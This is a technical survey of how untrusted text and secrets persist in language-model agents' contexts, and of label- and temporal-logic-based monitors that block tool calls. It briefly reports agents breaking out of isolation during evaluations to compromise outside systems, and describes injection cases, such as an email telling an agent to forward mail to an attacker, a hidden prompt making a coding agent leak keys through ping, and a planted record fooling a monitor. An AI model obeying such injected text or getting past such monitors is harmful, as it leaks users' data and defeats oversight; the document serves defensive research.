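# Context contamination as a persistent state in language-model agents

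## What enters an agent's context and why it stays there

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a language model and acting on its outputs. It might read files, search the web or send email for a user. At every call, the program gives the model a text called the context, which is all the model has to work from apart from its training. The context contains the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier outputs and the results of any tools the agent has used.

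An agent's context is contaminated when it contains text from an untrusted source, such as a stranger's email, or a secret that only certain people may read. This text usually stays in the context after the agent has finished with it, so it is still there when the model makes later choices. Much of the work on this problem uses ideas from information-flow control, a field of computer security that deals with tagging data with restrictions and tracking where it goes.

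### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the machine and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that prints a file. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends both the request and the result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user. If the user replies, the program appends the reply and the cycle starts again.

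In symbols, let *h*ₙ be the history at the *n*th call, *o*ₙ the tool request that the model outputs, and *r*ₙ the result. Then

*h*ₙ₊₁ = *h*ₙ + *o*ₙ + *r*ₙ,

where + means "followed by". A result that arrives at step 3 is therefore part of *h*₄, *h*₅ and every later history. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user. If the third of two hundred calls fetched a web page, the model chooses the other 197 with that page in its input.

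The model keeps no state between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation each time, because the interface doesn't store it. To avoid this resending, Anthropic has a trial feature that stores the conversation on its own servers, and OpenAI lets developers link a request to an earlier response by its identifier. These features change who stores the history but not its contents. OpenAI, for example, still bills all the earlier input in a chain as input. Developers can also resume a conversation stored by OpenAI in another session or on another device.

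Developers also have a financial reason to leave old text where it is. Providers can reuse the computation from an earlier call only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one. Codex's developers therefore avoid editing earlier messages. When the user changes a permission setting midway through a session, Codex appends a new message to record the change. If it instead cut a suspicious web page out of the middle of the history, the provider could not reuse the computation for anything after that point.

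An agent's context eventually fills up, but this takes longer than it used to. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens (word fragments) for the company's current models, and the interface preserves earlier turns completely by default. Developers can clear old tool results or use compaction, which replaces a long context with a model-written summary so that work can continue. The length of the context usually triggers these steps, and neither is a response to dangerous text.

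### How one read can steer a later action

Ordinary programs keep commands and data apart. A well-written database application, for instance, passes a customer's name to the database through a separate channel, so the database doesn't run any commands the name contains. Language models have no separate channel for data. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes agents' vulnerability to prompt injection to the way instructions and tool results share one context, with only textual markers between them, and the model processes them as a single sequence. Text from outside can therefore imitate an instruction from the user.

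In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material the agent fetches, whereas in a direct injection the attacker types them into the prompt. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize recent project emails and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains a sentence telling the agent to disregard its instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. The agent has to read the emails and use the email tool to do what the user asked, and nothing in the loop separates the user's sentence from the attacker's.

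Telling the model to ignore every instruction in a tool result would not work, because some tasks consist of following such instructions. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete whatever is due today in a to-do app. Wang and colleagues found that existing defences and benchmarks largely overlook these tasks, and that this makes defences that block outside text look better than they are.

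Models have become harder to hijack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Every model was hijacked at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the end of July, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers with fifteen tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A single try against Sol worked 3.1% of the time. Fifteen independent tries at that rate would succeed about 38% of the time, so the tries are evidently not independent, and some scenarios must be much easier to attack than others. Still, an attacker who can send several emails is much more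 likely to succeed than one who can send only one. These rates justify continued work on the models, but no one can promise that a given email is harmless.

Secrets can also enter an agent's context without an attacker. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a coding assistant whose project instructions pointed it to an access token in a configuration file. The same file held production passwords and credentials for a human resources system. Over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file in ten sessions. Each time, the file's contents went to the external AI service that ran the model, because whatever a tool returns becomes part of the next request to the model.

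Attacks often combine untrusted text and private data in the same context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses a case in which a prompt hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read secrets such as API keys from a private file. The agent then ran `ping`, a command that checks whether a network address responds, with a secret included in the address, so the machine sent the secret out when it looked the address up. Claude Code needed human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`, which was listed as harmless. Both the hidden prompt and the secret were in the context when the model chose the command.

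### Whom the usual threat model trusts

Costa and colleagues use a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do, in which the user's messages, the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the model are trusted. The attacker can't see the exchanges between agent and model, but can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls. They classify the results of a company database search as trusted and confidential, and the results of a public web search as untrusted and public. The web search may itself be visible to outsiders, for example in a website's traffic statistics. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumptions and also treats the tools' code as trusted.

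Not everyone accepts this division. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and also leaves most tools outside the trusted part of the system. Part of its evidence is an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, broke out of their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the model could propose any tool call.

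The two views lead to much the same precautions once hostile text is in the context, because a careful defender then plans for the worst from the model anyway. They differ when the context is clean. A "trusted" tag then shows that no outsider supplied the text, but it doesn't protect against a model that makes a mistake or pursues its own aims.

User messages can also contain untrustworthy text. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that a user may paste in text from an attacker's website without knowing what it contains. A system that assigns trust by sender will tag this text as trusted because it arrives in a user message.

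### Labels and the join

To reason about what a context contains, a system labels each piece of data with its integrity and confidentiality. Integrity is how far the data can be trusted, and in the simplest version is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Confidentiality is who may read the data. It can be either public or secret, but a set of permitted readers is more useful.

When an agent derives new data from old, the new data needs a label as well. The rule for working it out is called the join, written ⊔, and it keeps the restrictions of every source. For integrity,

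T ⊔ U = U,

so a summary of one trusted report and one untrusted web page is untrusted. For confidentiality, the join keeps only the readers whom all the sources allow. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, then for text drawn from both

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

A may not see the second document and D may not see the first, so neither may see a mixture.

Labels ordered this way, from less to more restrictive, form a lattice, a partially ordered set in which any two labels have a least restrictive label at least as strict as both. (In a full lattice, any two labels also have a most restrictive label no stricter than either, but this work does not need it.) If each part of the label has two values, public, trusted data is at the bottom and secret, untrusted data is at the top. Secret, trusted data and public, untrusted data are in between, and neither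 ranks above the other. Kravchenko and colleagues reverse the order, placing stricter labels lower, and get identical results by intersecting the sets of readers and taking the minimum trust level when they combine labels.

A model's output poses a difficulty, because nobody can say exactly which parts of the context shaped it. Costa and colleagues take the cautious course and give the output the join of everything the model received. If the messages so far have labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the context has the label

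*L*ₙ = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ,

and so does whatever the model outputs next. Adding a message can leave *L* as it was or make it stricter, but can never relax it. Ten trusted messages after one untrusted email still give an untrusted context. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that with finitely many labels the tightening must stop at some point. With five possible readers and two levels of trust, for example, it can happen at most six times. By then nobody may read the data and nothing in the context counts as trusted, which is small comfort to a user with work left to do.

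### The two standard policies

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues aim to ensure that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input cannot trigger a consequential action. An action is consequential if it is a tool call whose effect would matter if an attacker caused it, such as making a payment or sending a message. Costa and colleagues implement this aim, and a corresponding one for protecting secrets, as two checks that ordinary code performs just before a tool runs.

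1. **Trusted action.** A consequential call may go ahead only if the choice of tool and all the arguments have the integrity label T. In a simple agent the arguments come out of the same model call as the choice, so the check amounts to asking whether the context was trusted.
2. **Permitted flow.** Suppose a call sends data that only the readers in a set *S* may see, and the recipients form a set *R*. The call may go ahead only if every recipient is a permitted reader, that is, if *R* ⊆ *S*.

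The second check limits where data can end up, but it does not stop an injection. An attacker's text can still make the agent send a misleading message to a colleague who is entitled to read everything in it. The first check used alone lets secrets out, but only when the context was trusted, in which case the user presumably intended it. For example, a client might ask an agent to send a confidential contract to a lawyer. Kolluri and colleagues allow for such cases by letting a tool that sends data out run if it passes either check. A stricter deployment can require both, but it would then refuse the client's request.

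Both policies depend on the tools being classified correctly. A system that lists `ping` as harmless never applies either check to it. Labels also don't capture what an observer can infer from the order of an agent's tool calls. If an agent reads a secret and then calls one public tool rather than another, the choice may reveal something about the secret even when the arguments don't. Costa and colleagues deliberately leave this gap open, because closing it would in effect mean barring every publicly visible call after the agent had read any secret.

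### An example in five steps

We can compare the different ways of tracking and ending contamination using one short trace, which is an ordered record of an agent's events. Dana's assistant has access to a calendar, a mailbox and a messaging tool. Dana asks it to find a free hour on Thursday, check what a new enquiry is about, and write to a supplier to propose a meeting.

| Step | Event | Label of the new material |
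|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads Dana's private calendar | trusted; only Dana may read it |
| 2 | The agent reads an email from a stranger | untrusted; anyone may read it |
| 3 | The agent sends a message to the supplier's outside address | to be worked out |
| 4 | The program performs a reset: it discards the context, and the next model call starts without it | none |
| 5 | Dana types a fresh request, to tell the supplier that the office is closed on Monday, and the agent sends that message | request: trusted; anyone may read it |

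For simplicity, we assume that only Dana writes to the calendar and that the supplier is not permitted to read it. Real calendars also contain other people's invitations, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat calendar entries as a possible route for injections. We also assume that sending a message is a consequential action that moves data out, so both policies apply to steps 3 and 5.

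## Contamination defined as a state that events begin and end

Dana's assistant should not write to the supplier at step 3 but may at step 5. Both calls use the same tool and address, so a program can distinguish them only by checking what the context contains at each point. One way to do this is to keep two facts up to date, "the context contains untrusted text" and "the context contains a secret", with a fixed list of the events that change each one.

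### Fluents and inertia

In logic, a fluent is a fact that can change over time. The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, is a logic for inferring from a record of events which fluents are true at a given time. An event can initiate a fluent, which makes it true, or terminate it, which makes it false. A fluent is true at time *t* if some event before *t* initiated it and no event in between terminated it. A fluent therefore stays as it is until an event changes it. This property is called inertia.

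Early attempts to describe robots in logic had no such general rule, so they needed a separate axiom for everything that an action left alone, for example that moving a block does not change its colour. This is the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that it is not enough to assume that as little as possible changes. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires at a turkey called Fred. The logic permits the expected ending, but also one in which the gun becomes unloaded without cause and Fred survives. Such a logic would let an agent's context become clean while the agent was doing something unrelated. The event calculus rules this out because waiting does not terminate any state.

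For an agent, the two fluents need only a short list of events:

| Fluent | Initiating event | Terminating event |
|---|---|---|
| *untrusted* | Text with the integrity label U enters the context | Reset |
| *secret* | Text that only some people may read enters the context | Reset |

The initiating events include more than tool results. A user may paste in text from a website, or the program may load notes the agent saved last week, in which case the context can be contaminated from the start. Later trusted messages, finishing with the email, and approving a single call do not terminate either fluent. In the system of Kravchenko and colleagues, an approval lets one exact call through and leaves the context's label unchanged. The table assumes that a reset removes the text, which depends on how the program works.

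The single fluent *secret* is a simplification. To handle sets of permitted readers, the program needs one fluent for each person: "the context contains something this person may not read". Each fluent can turn on only once between resets, which is why five readers and two levels of trust allow at most six tightenings.

### The same state as a temporal formula

A monitor is a program that checks a trace against a rule as the trace grows. Many monitors accept rules in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "once" and "since" to ordinary logic. The formula "*p* since *q*" is true at a step if *q* was true at that step or an earlier one, and *p* has been true at every step after it. The first fluent then becomes

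*untrusted* = (¬*reset*) since *read_untrusted*,

where ¬ means "not". In words, the agent has read untrusted text and the program has not reset the context since then. The formula for *secret* has the same form.

A monitor doesn't have to search the whole trace to evaluate this. Let *u*ₙ be the value of *untrusted* just after step *n*, with *u*₀ false if the context starts clean. Then

*u*ₙ = *read_untrusted*ₙ ∨ (¬*reset*ₙ ∧ *u*ₙ₋₁),

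where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The monitor needs only the previous value and the current event, so one bit of memory is enough. In effect it runs an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states, and this one has two:

| Current state | After an untrusted read | After a reset | After any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Contaminated | Clean | Clean |
| Contaminated | Contaminated | Clean | Contaminated |

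One event can be both a reset and a read. For example, the program might discard the context and, in the same step, load a file of notes copied from a suspicious web page. The formula then makes *untrusted* true, which is correct because the suspicious text is in the new context.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, uses this automaton's behaviour as a condition in a proof about agents, checked with the proof assistant Isabelle. The state, which Dongol calls taint, must be off at the start. Only an untrusted read that the monitor allows may turn it on, and it must then stay on until a new session turns it off. A denied read changes nothing, because the text never reaches the model.

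### The five steps evaluated

The table below gives the value of both fluents before and after each step of Dana's example.

| Step | Event | *untrusted* before | *secret* before | *untrusted* after | *secret* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads Dana's calendar | false | false | false | true |
| 2 | The agent reads a stranger's email | false | true | true | true |
| 3 | The agent tries to write to the supplier | true | true | true | true |
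| 4 | The program resets the context | true | true | false | false |
| 5 | Dana types a fresh request and the agent writes to the supplier | false | false | false | false |

At step 3 the proposed message takes on the restrictions of everything in the context, so it is untrusted and only Dana may read it. It fails the trusted-action check because *untrusted* is true, and it fails the permitted-flow check because the supplier is not a permitted reader, so the monitor blocks it. At step 5 both fluents are false, so the message passes both checks.

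The block at step 3 would happen whatever the email said, even if it were a polite enquiry from a real customer. The order of the agent's actions does matter under Kolluri and colleagues' rule that either check is enough. The agent could have written to the supplier straight after step 1, when the context held a secret but nothing untrusted, then read the email and finished everything Dana asked for. A deployment that requires both checks would have blocked the message in either order.

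### Rules about events alone

The rule "after an untrusted read, never send" blocks a send if *once read_untrusted* is true, where "once" means at this step or any earlier one. Because a trace only gets longer, this condition stays true after the first untrusted read. At step 5 the rule still blocks Dana's message about Monday, although the stranger's email left the context at step 4.

We can repair the rule by adding the missing event, so that after an untrusted read the agent may not send until a reset. This is equivalent to blocking sends while the fluent *untrusted* is true, so we can write any policy with events that we can write with the fluent. But the fluent makes policies easier to maintain. A developer who adds a second way to clear the context can change the fluent's definition once, instead of finding and editing every rule that mentions an untrusted read.

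Rules can also end the state too early. In an example that Dongol calls Stale Loop, an agent repeatedly reads the day's confidential report, posts it to the user's own workspace and then reads an email. The monitor removes the sending tool whenever the agent reads an email and restores it when the next report arrives, because the report comes from a trusted source. But the previous email is still in the context, and an instruction in it can make the agent send the new report to the attacker. In a corrected version, each round begins with a new session, and only the new session restores the tool. Dongol proves that the first version leaks and the second is secure against this attack, as long as the model does not obey injected instructions forever.

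Some rules about events should nevertheless still apply after a reset. If an agent has paid an invoice, discarding its context doesn't return the money, so a rule against paying twice must remain in force. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore keep a log of completed effects separate from the label on the context. If a rule requires that an effect has never happened, nothing the agent does after that effect can satisfy the rule again, and only an authorised exception can allow a call that the rule blocks.

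An event can also be weaker evidence than it appears. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, present a policy language in which a rule can require a review between reading a document and sending something, but they point out that such a review does not show that anyone reviewed every input. If the agent merges two documents and a colleague has checked only one, the event rule is satisfied, but the label on the merged text still carries the restrictions of both.

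### A published contract for reconfirmation

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe ContrAgent, a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls against temporal rules called contracts. One contract has the description "send needs reconfirm after untrusted read". With the symbols and abbreviated tool names written out, the printed formula is

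(¬*send* until *confirm*) or (always ¬*send*).

It does not mention a read. It requires one confirmation before the first send, whether or not the agent has read anything untrusted, and has no further effect after that. Apart from the tool names, it is the same formula that they give for issuing a refund only after a policy check. We can compare the formula with its description on some short traces:

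| Trace | Printed formula | Description |
|---|---|---|
| send | violation | no violation |
| read untrusted, send | violation | violation |
| read untrusted, confirm, send | no violation | no violation |
| confirm, read untrusted, send | no violation | violation |
| confirm, send, read untrusted, send, send | no violation | violation |

The last two rows are the dangerous ones because no confirmation follows the read. Once a user confirms one harmless message, the printed formula permits every later send, including those after the agent opens a hostile email. Xiao and colleagues report that ContrAgent caught a violating trace for this contract and raised no alarm on a compliant one. A simple pair of traces, such as the second and third rows, would give that result without revealing the problem.

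The intended rule was probably

always (*read_untrusted* → ((¬*send* until *confirm*) or (always ¬*send*))),

where → means "implies". This version gives the right answer for all five traces. We would still have to add a reset as an alternative to a confirmation, or the agent would need confirmation for text it no longer has. It also lets one confirmation after a read cover every send until the next untrusted read, although the hostile text is still in the context for all of them. For that reason it is safer to record a confirmation as a separate fact than to let it switch *untrusted* off. ContrAgent could do this already, because its monitor can store named facts about a session and its contracts can test them.

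The flaw in the printed formula doesn't invalidate ContrAgent's benchmark results on injection, because they came from a more elaborate rule. The benchmark, AgentDojo, plants attackers' instructions in emails, calendar entries and other tool results. Xiao and colleagues blocked a call with side effects if its target appeared in a tool result but not in the user's message or on a list of legitimate targets for the task. On recorded runs of GPT-4o, this cut successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1%, while completed tasks in runs without an attack fell only from 72.6% to 71.8%. The rule would probably do worse in a real deployment, because the list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's own reference solutions, which wouldn't be available there.

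The better evidence for ContrAgent comes from rules about the order of ordinary business steps. In live tests on seven customer-service domains with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it raised correct blocking of forbidden tasks from 32% to 98%, while completion of permitted tasks fell only from 91% to 90%.

### Checking a call before it runs

In the event calculus, an event changes a fluent only from the next moment on, so the state before a call does not include anything the call itself reads. This is usually right, because the model chose the call without seeing its result, but it is wrong when one tool both reads and sends.

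Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of `share_legal_packet`, a tool in their suite of simulated office tasks that reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company in a single call. Suppose the context is clean when the agent proposes the call. A monitor that checks the state at that point finds no secret and lets the call run. It records that the context contains finance data only after the tool has sent the email.

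To prevent this, each tool needs a declaration *d* of what it will add to the context, and the monitor must join *d* to *L*, the label before the call, and check the call against *L* ⊔ *d*. For the legal packet, *L* permits every reader and *d* permits only the finance department, so the join permits only the finance department. Because the outside recipient is not a permitted reader, the monitor blocks the call before the tool opens the ledger. Kravchenko and colleagues state in Proposition 4 that, for some tools and starting labels, a check on *L* allows a call that a check on *L* ⊔ *d* blocks. The "since" formula gives the same protection if the monitor adds the proposed call to the trace as both a read and a send, because "since" counts the current step.

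The join ignores the order of events inside a call, which makes it too strict for some tools. A tool that posts a message to a public forum and then returns the replies would fail a trust check on the joined label, even though the model had seen none of the replies when it wrote the message. A developer could avoid this by splitting the tool in two.

A declaration can also be wrong, so Kravchenko and colleagues check the actual result again before it enters the context. This second check protects later calls, but it can't recall an email that the tool has already sent. The guarantee for combined tools therefore depends on accurate declarations.

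The state must also change before the model can act on what it has read. Dongol compares three agents that give up their sending tool at different points. The first reads an untrusted email and then a secret before giving up the tool, so an injected instruction can make it send the secret. The second gives up the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, which protects the secret but not data already in the agent's memory. Only the third, which gives up the tool before reading the email, is safe against every injection that consists of a single call. A monitor that switches *untrusted* on as part of the read achieves the same thing, because the model never produces an output with the email present and the tool still available.

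Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, distinguishes an attempt from a completed effect, which matters when a call is blocked. Suppose a monitor checks the rule "the agent never requests a forbidden send". If the monitor blocks step 3, the agent has still made the request, so the rule stays broken for the rest of the trace. A program that refuses every call while any rule is broken will then refuse step 5 too. Ferrando instead proposes a gate that evaluates the current request using the relevant history, and a separate audit log that records the failed attempt. Wiping the monitor's memory after each refusal would be a poor substitute, because it could erase an approval or, in our case, the fact that the context is still contaminated.

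Ferrando also proves that such a gate keeps every completed sequence of effects safe under four conditions: every effect passes through the gate, the program handles requests one at a time, the gate rejects every unsafe request, and a rejection stops the tool. A browser that the agent can use without going through the gate violates the first condition.

### How existing monitors represent the state

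*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) presents Agent-C, a monitor that keeps a trace of each tool call with its arguments, its output and selected facts about the tools' state just before the call. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses a logic solver to check whether the trace still satisfies the rules. If the trace breaks a rule, Agent-C has the model generate a different call.

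One of its rules is that a customer-service agent must identify a customer before it looks up an order. The rule requires that an earlier identity check succeeded and that the order belongs to the identified customer. The second condition uses a function that reads the order's owner from the shop's records. Tool developers have to write such functions.

On retail and airline tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Blocking a bad call doesn't have to reduce the number of tasks completed, at least when the model can try again.

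Agent-C's "before" rules have the same limitation as "once". One example in the paper requires the agent to open a file at some point before reading it, so an agent that opens the file, closes it and then reads it satisfies the rule. A rule that a reset must come before a send would also allow the agent to read a new untrusted email between the reset and the send. A developer could avoid this by using Agent-C's functions for reading state, storing *untrusted* as part of the tools' state and forbidding sending while it is true. Because Agent-C reads the state just before the call, the function would also have to account for what the proposed call was about to read.

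Dongol's monitor holds the state in a different form, as the set *C* of tools that the agent may currently use. It denies any call to a tool outside *C*, and it updates the set as follows:

- after an allowed untrusted read, it removes a fixed group of tools from *C*;
- after a trusted input, it may add tools to *C*;
- after other events, it leaves *C* as it was.

A version for repeated tasks can also restore tools when a new session begins. If the fixed group contains the sending tools, their absence from *C* is equivalent to *untrusted*. Dongol notes that this amounts to the trusted-action policy of Costa and colleagues with one label for the whole context.

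Dongol judges the monitor by comparing an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if an attacker watching it can tell two values of the user's data apart only when they could also do so by watching the reference agent. This allows for information that the task reveals anyway. If an assistant's job is to send Alice's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an injection that makes it send the calendar does not make it insecure, but one that makes it send a password reset code does.

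By the main theorem, the agent is relatively secure if the monitor, at the first untrusted read, removes every tool an injection can call and no trusted input restores them. This holds for every plan and for a very wide range of ways the model might obey the attacker. It requires, among other things, that each injection causes a single call and that the attacker sees only the messages that get out, not their timing or the monitor's refusals.

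The theorem covers only agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted, which excludes the common loop in which the model chooses each call as it goes. It also doesn't measure usefulness. If the task includes replying to an email, removing the sending tool prevents the reply. The reference agent can't reply either, so the comparison doesn't reveal the loss, and a monitor that denied every call would pass it.

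### What recorded traces leave out

Ferrando states that if two histories give the monitor the same trace but require different answers, no monitor can be right about both. For instance, if the program doesn't report resets, "read untrusted, reset, send" and "read untrusted, send" produce the same trace, so the monitor must either block both or allow both.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how far existing recordings support temporal rules. Without running any agents, they replayed published traces through a monitor called MonPoly. The traces came from AgentDojo and from STAC, a set of attacks in which innocent-looking tool calls lead up to a harmful one. Five general rules required earlier approval for deleting things, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out, and operating devices or changing settings.

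| Traces | Runs in which a rule fired | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o without an attack | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

The rules raise false alarms far too often for automatic blocking. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, they fired on 79.2% of the harmless runs. But the figures are weak evidence about temporal logic, because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs that Kekatos and colleagues examined contains an approval event. Without one, "no payment without an earlier approval" amounts to "no payment", and a list of forbidden words would work equally well.

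In an AgentDojo run, the user sends one message at the start and has no opportunity to approve anything afterward, so better extraction would not recover the missing approvals. In τ-bench, where the user and the agent converse, 52.5% of traces contain explicit permission before the agent changes any data.

Rules that used more of the history did better. One of them flagged a transfer only if the payee had not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data. Compared with flagging every payment, this rule reduced false alarms in the banking tasks from 44.0% to 24.0%, but also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. Planting one line of text that looked like an account record made the monitor accept the attacker's account in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to accept a payee only if it appeared in the result of a lookup that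 the agent had actually made. No planted line got past the new rule, and it detected as many attacks as before with no extra false alarms. An attacker who controls the account database could still defeat it.

None of these tests evaluated *untrusted* as a fluent, and the recordings could hardly support one. They don't include how far each source can be trusted, which a monitor needs to decide when the state begins, or a session identifier, which could show when it ends. Both are among twelve fields that Kekatos and colleagues propose for future benchmarks, along with timestamps, approval identifiers and the state before and after each call. The logic can already express this kind of state. On a trace that Kekatos and colleagues wrote themselves, MonPoly enforced a rule that a building's temperature setting may exceed 28 degrees only while maintenance mode is on. That rule uses the formula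 (¬*maintenance_off*) since *maintenance_on*, which has the same form as ours.

### Who classifies the sources

Someone has to specify which reads the automaton should treat as untrusted. Shivakumar and colleagues assign this job to the application, meaning the developers who connect the agent to its tools. They must declare where each tool's data comes from, what the tool does and which lookups count as authoritative. The agent may not change these declarations, since an injected instruction could otherwise relabel the attacker's email as trusted. The monitor derives the labels of new data from the declarations but cannot check that they are correct.

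A mail program can work perfectly and still return a message that an attacker wrote, so its results should begin the state *untrusted*. Shivakumar and colleagues treat a designated field in a staff directory as trusted, because the application relies on the directory for correct addresses. If an attacker takes over the directory, the monitor will follow its rules and approve the wrong address. Dana's calendar would also need a different label if it accepted invitations from outsiders, and *untrusted* would then be true after step 1.

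Few organisations will classify every tool before they start using an agent. Kravchenko and colleagues allow for this by labelling the results of an unclassified tool "unknown", which counts as neither trusted nor untrusted. The agent can keep using such results until it proposes a call whose check depends on the missing label. A procedure that the developers registered in advance may then supply the label, within limits they have set. If there is no such procedure, or it fails, the monitor blocks the call.

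## One label for the whole session

The simplest way to track contamination is to keep one label for the whole context and attach it to everything the model produces next. This takes a few lines of code and requires no knowledge of how the model works. The drawback is that a single read can restrict everything the agent does for the rest of the session.

### How the label moves through the agent loop

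Costa and colleagues set out the procedure in two short algorithms. One is a loop that calls the model, runs the tools and applies the policy checks. The other is a basic planner, which here means the code that keeps the history with its label *L* and turns the model's outputs into tool calls. When the stranger's email reaches Dana's assistant, the two work as follows:

1. The loop hands the email to the planner with its label ℓ, which is "untrusted, anyone may read".
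2. The planner appends the email to the history and replaces *L* with *L* ⊔ ℓ.
3. The loop sends the history to the model and gives the model's output the new label *L*.
4. If the output is a tool call, the planner puts that label on the choice of tool and on every argument.
5. The loop applies the policy checks to these labels and runs the tool only if they pass.
6. The loop labels the result with the join of the call's label, the arguments' labels and the labels of all stored data that the tool may have read. It puts the same label on any stored data that the tool may have changed.

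Because of step 4, the supplier's address counts as untrusted once the model repeats it in a tool call, even if Dana typed it into the request and it was trusted at that point.

Step 6 can also make results from trusted sources untrusted. Suppose the assistant looks up the supplier in the company directory after reading the email. No outsider wrote the directory, but the email may have influenced which entry the assistant looked up, so the result is untrusted. Any note the assistant saves also keeps the label, provided the storage can hold a label alongside the text.

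A tool can label each field of its result separately, for example by marking an email's date as trusted and its subject line as untrusted. The basic planner gains nothing from this because it joins all the labels into one, so a single untrusted subject line makes the whole context untrusted.

In the published algorithm, a failed check ends the run. Costa and colleagues instead reported the refusal to the model in their experiments, so it could try something else. They don't check answers to the user because they treat these as inconsequential. A developer worried about malicious links in answers could apply a policy to them too.

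### Why the label can only tighten

Kravchenko and colleagues prove two simple results about a label of this kind. Write the label as a pair (*R*, *t*), where *R* is the set of people who may read everything in the context and *t* is the level of trust. If the session starts at (*R*₀, *t*₀) and the *i*th result has readers *A*ᵢ and trust level *r*ᵢ, then after *n* results

*R*ₙ = *R*₀ ∩ *A*₁ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ and *t*ₙ = min(*t*₀, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ).

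The program can keep one running pair and discard the individual labels. Neither the order of the reads nor reading the same document twice affects the final label.

The second result limits how often the label can tighten. Let *U* be the set of all possible readers and *T* the set of trust levels, numbered from 0 up to |*T*| − 1. Define

φ = |*R*| + *t*.

φ starts at no more than |*U*| + |*T*| − 1 and is never negative. Whenever the label tightens, *R* loses at least one reader or *t* falls by at least one level, so φ falls by at least 1. The label can therefore tighten at most |*U*| + |*T*| − 1 times, however many documents the agent reads. If a program starts each session at a special label above all the ordinary ones, the limit is one higher.

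For example, there might be four colleagues, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev, and three trust levels: 0 for strangers, 1 for business partners and 2 for the company's own data. The limit is then 4 + 3 − 1 = 6.

| Agent reads | Its readers | Its trust | Session's readers | Session's trust | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | all four | 2 | 6 |
| Staff handbook | all four | 2 | all four | 2 | 6 |
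| Salary file | Ana, Ben | 2 | Ana, Ben | 2 | 4 |
| Partner's invoice | all four | 1 | Ana, Ben | 1 | 3 |
| Public web page | all four | 0 | Ana, Ben | 0 | 2 |
| Ben's interview notes | Ben, Cleo | 2 | Ben | 0 | 1 |
| Another web page | all four | 0 | Ben | 0 | 1 |

The label tightened four times in this session, short of the limit of six, because the salary file removed two readers at once and one reader was left at the end. In practice, an agent can lose most of its freedom long before reaching the limit, and here the first web page alone reduced the trust level to zero.

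An agent therefore can't get a blocked call through by reading more. If a call fails because the context isn't trusted enough, or because a recipient isn't allowed to see everything in it, the call will also fail under any stricter label, and further reading can only make the label stricter. Fetching a reassuring document from a trusted source doesn't help, and neither does an attacker's planted message that claims to give permission. Kravchenko and colleagues state this for a fixed list of permitted readers, since an administrator could always add someone to the list.

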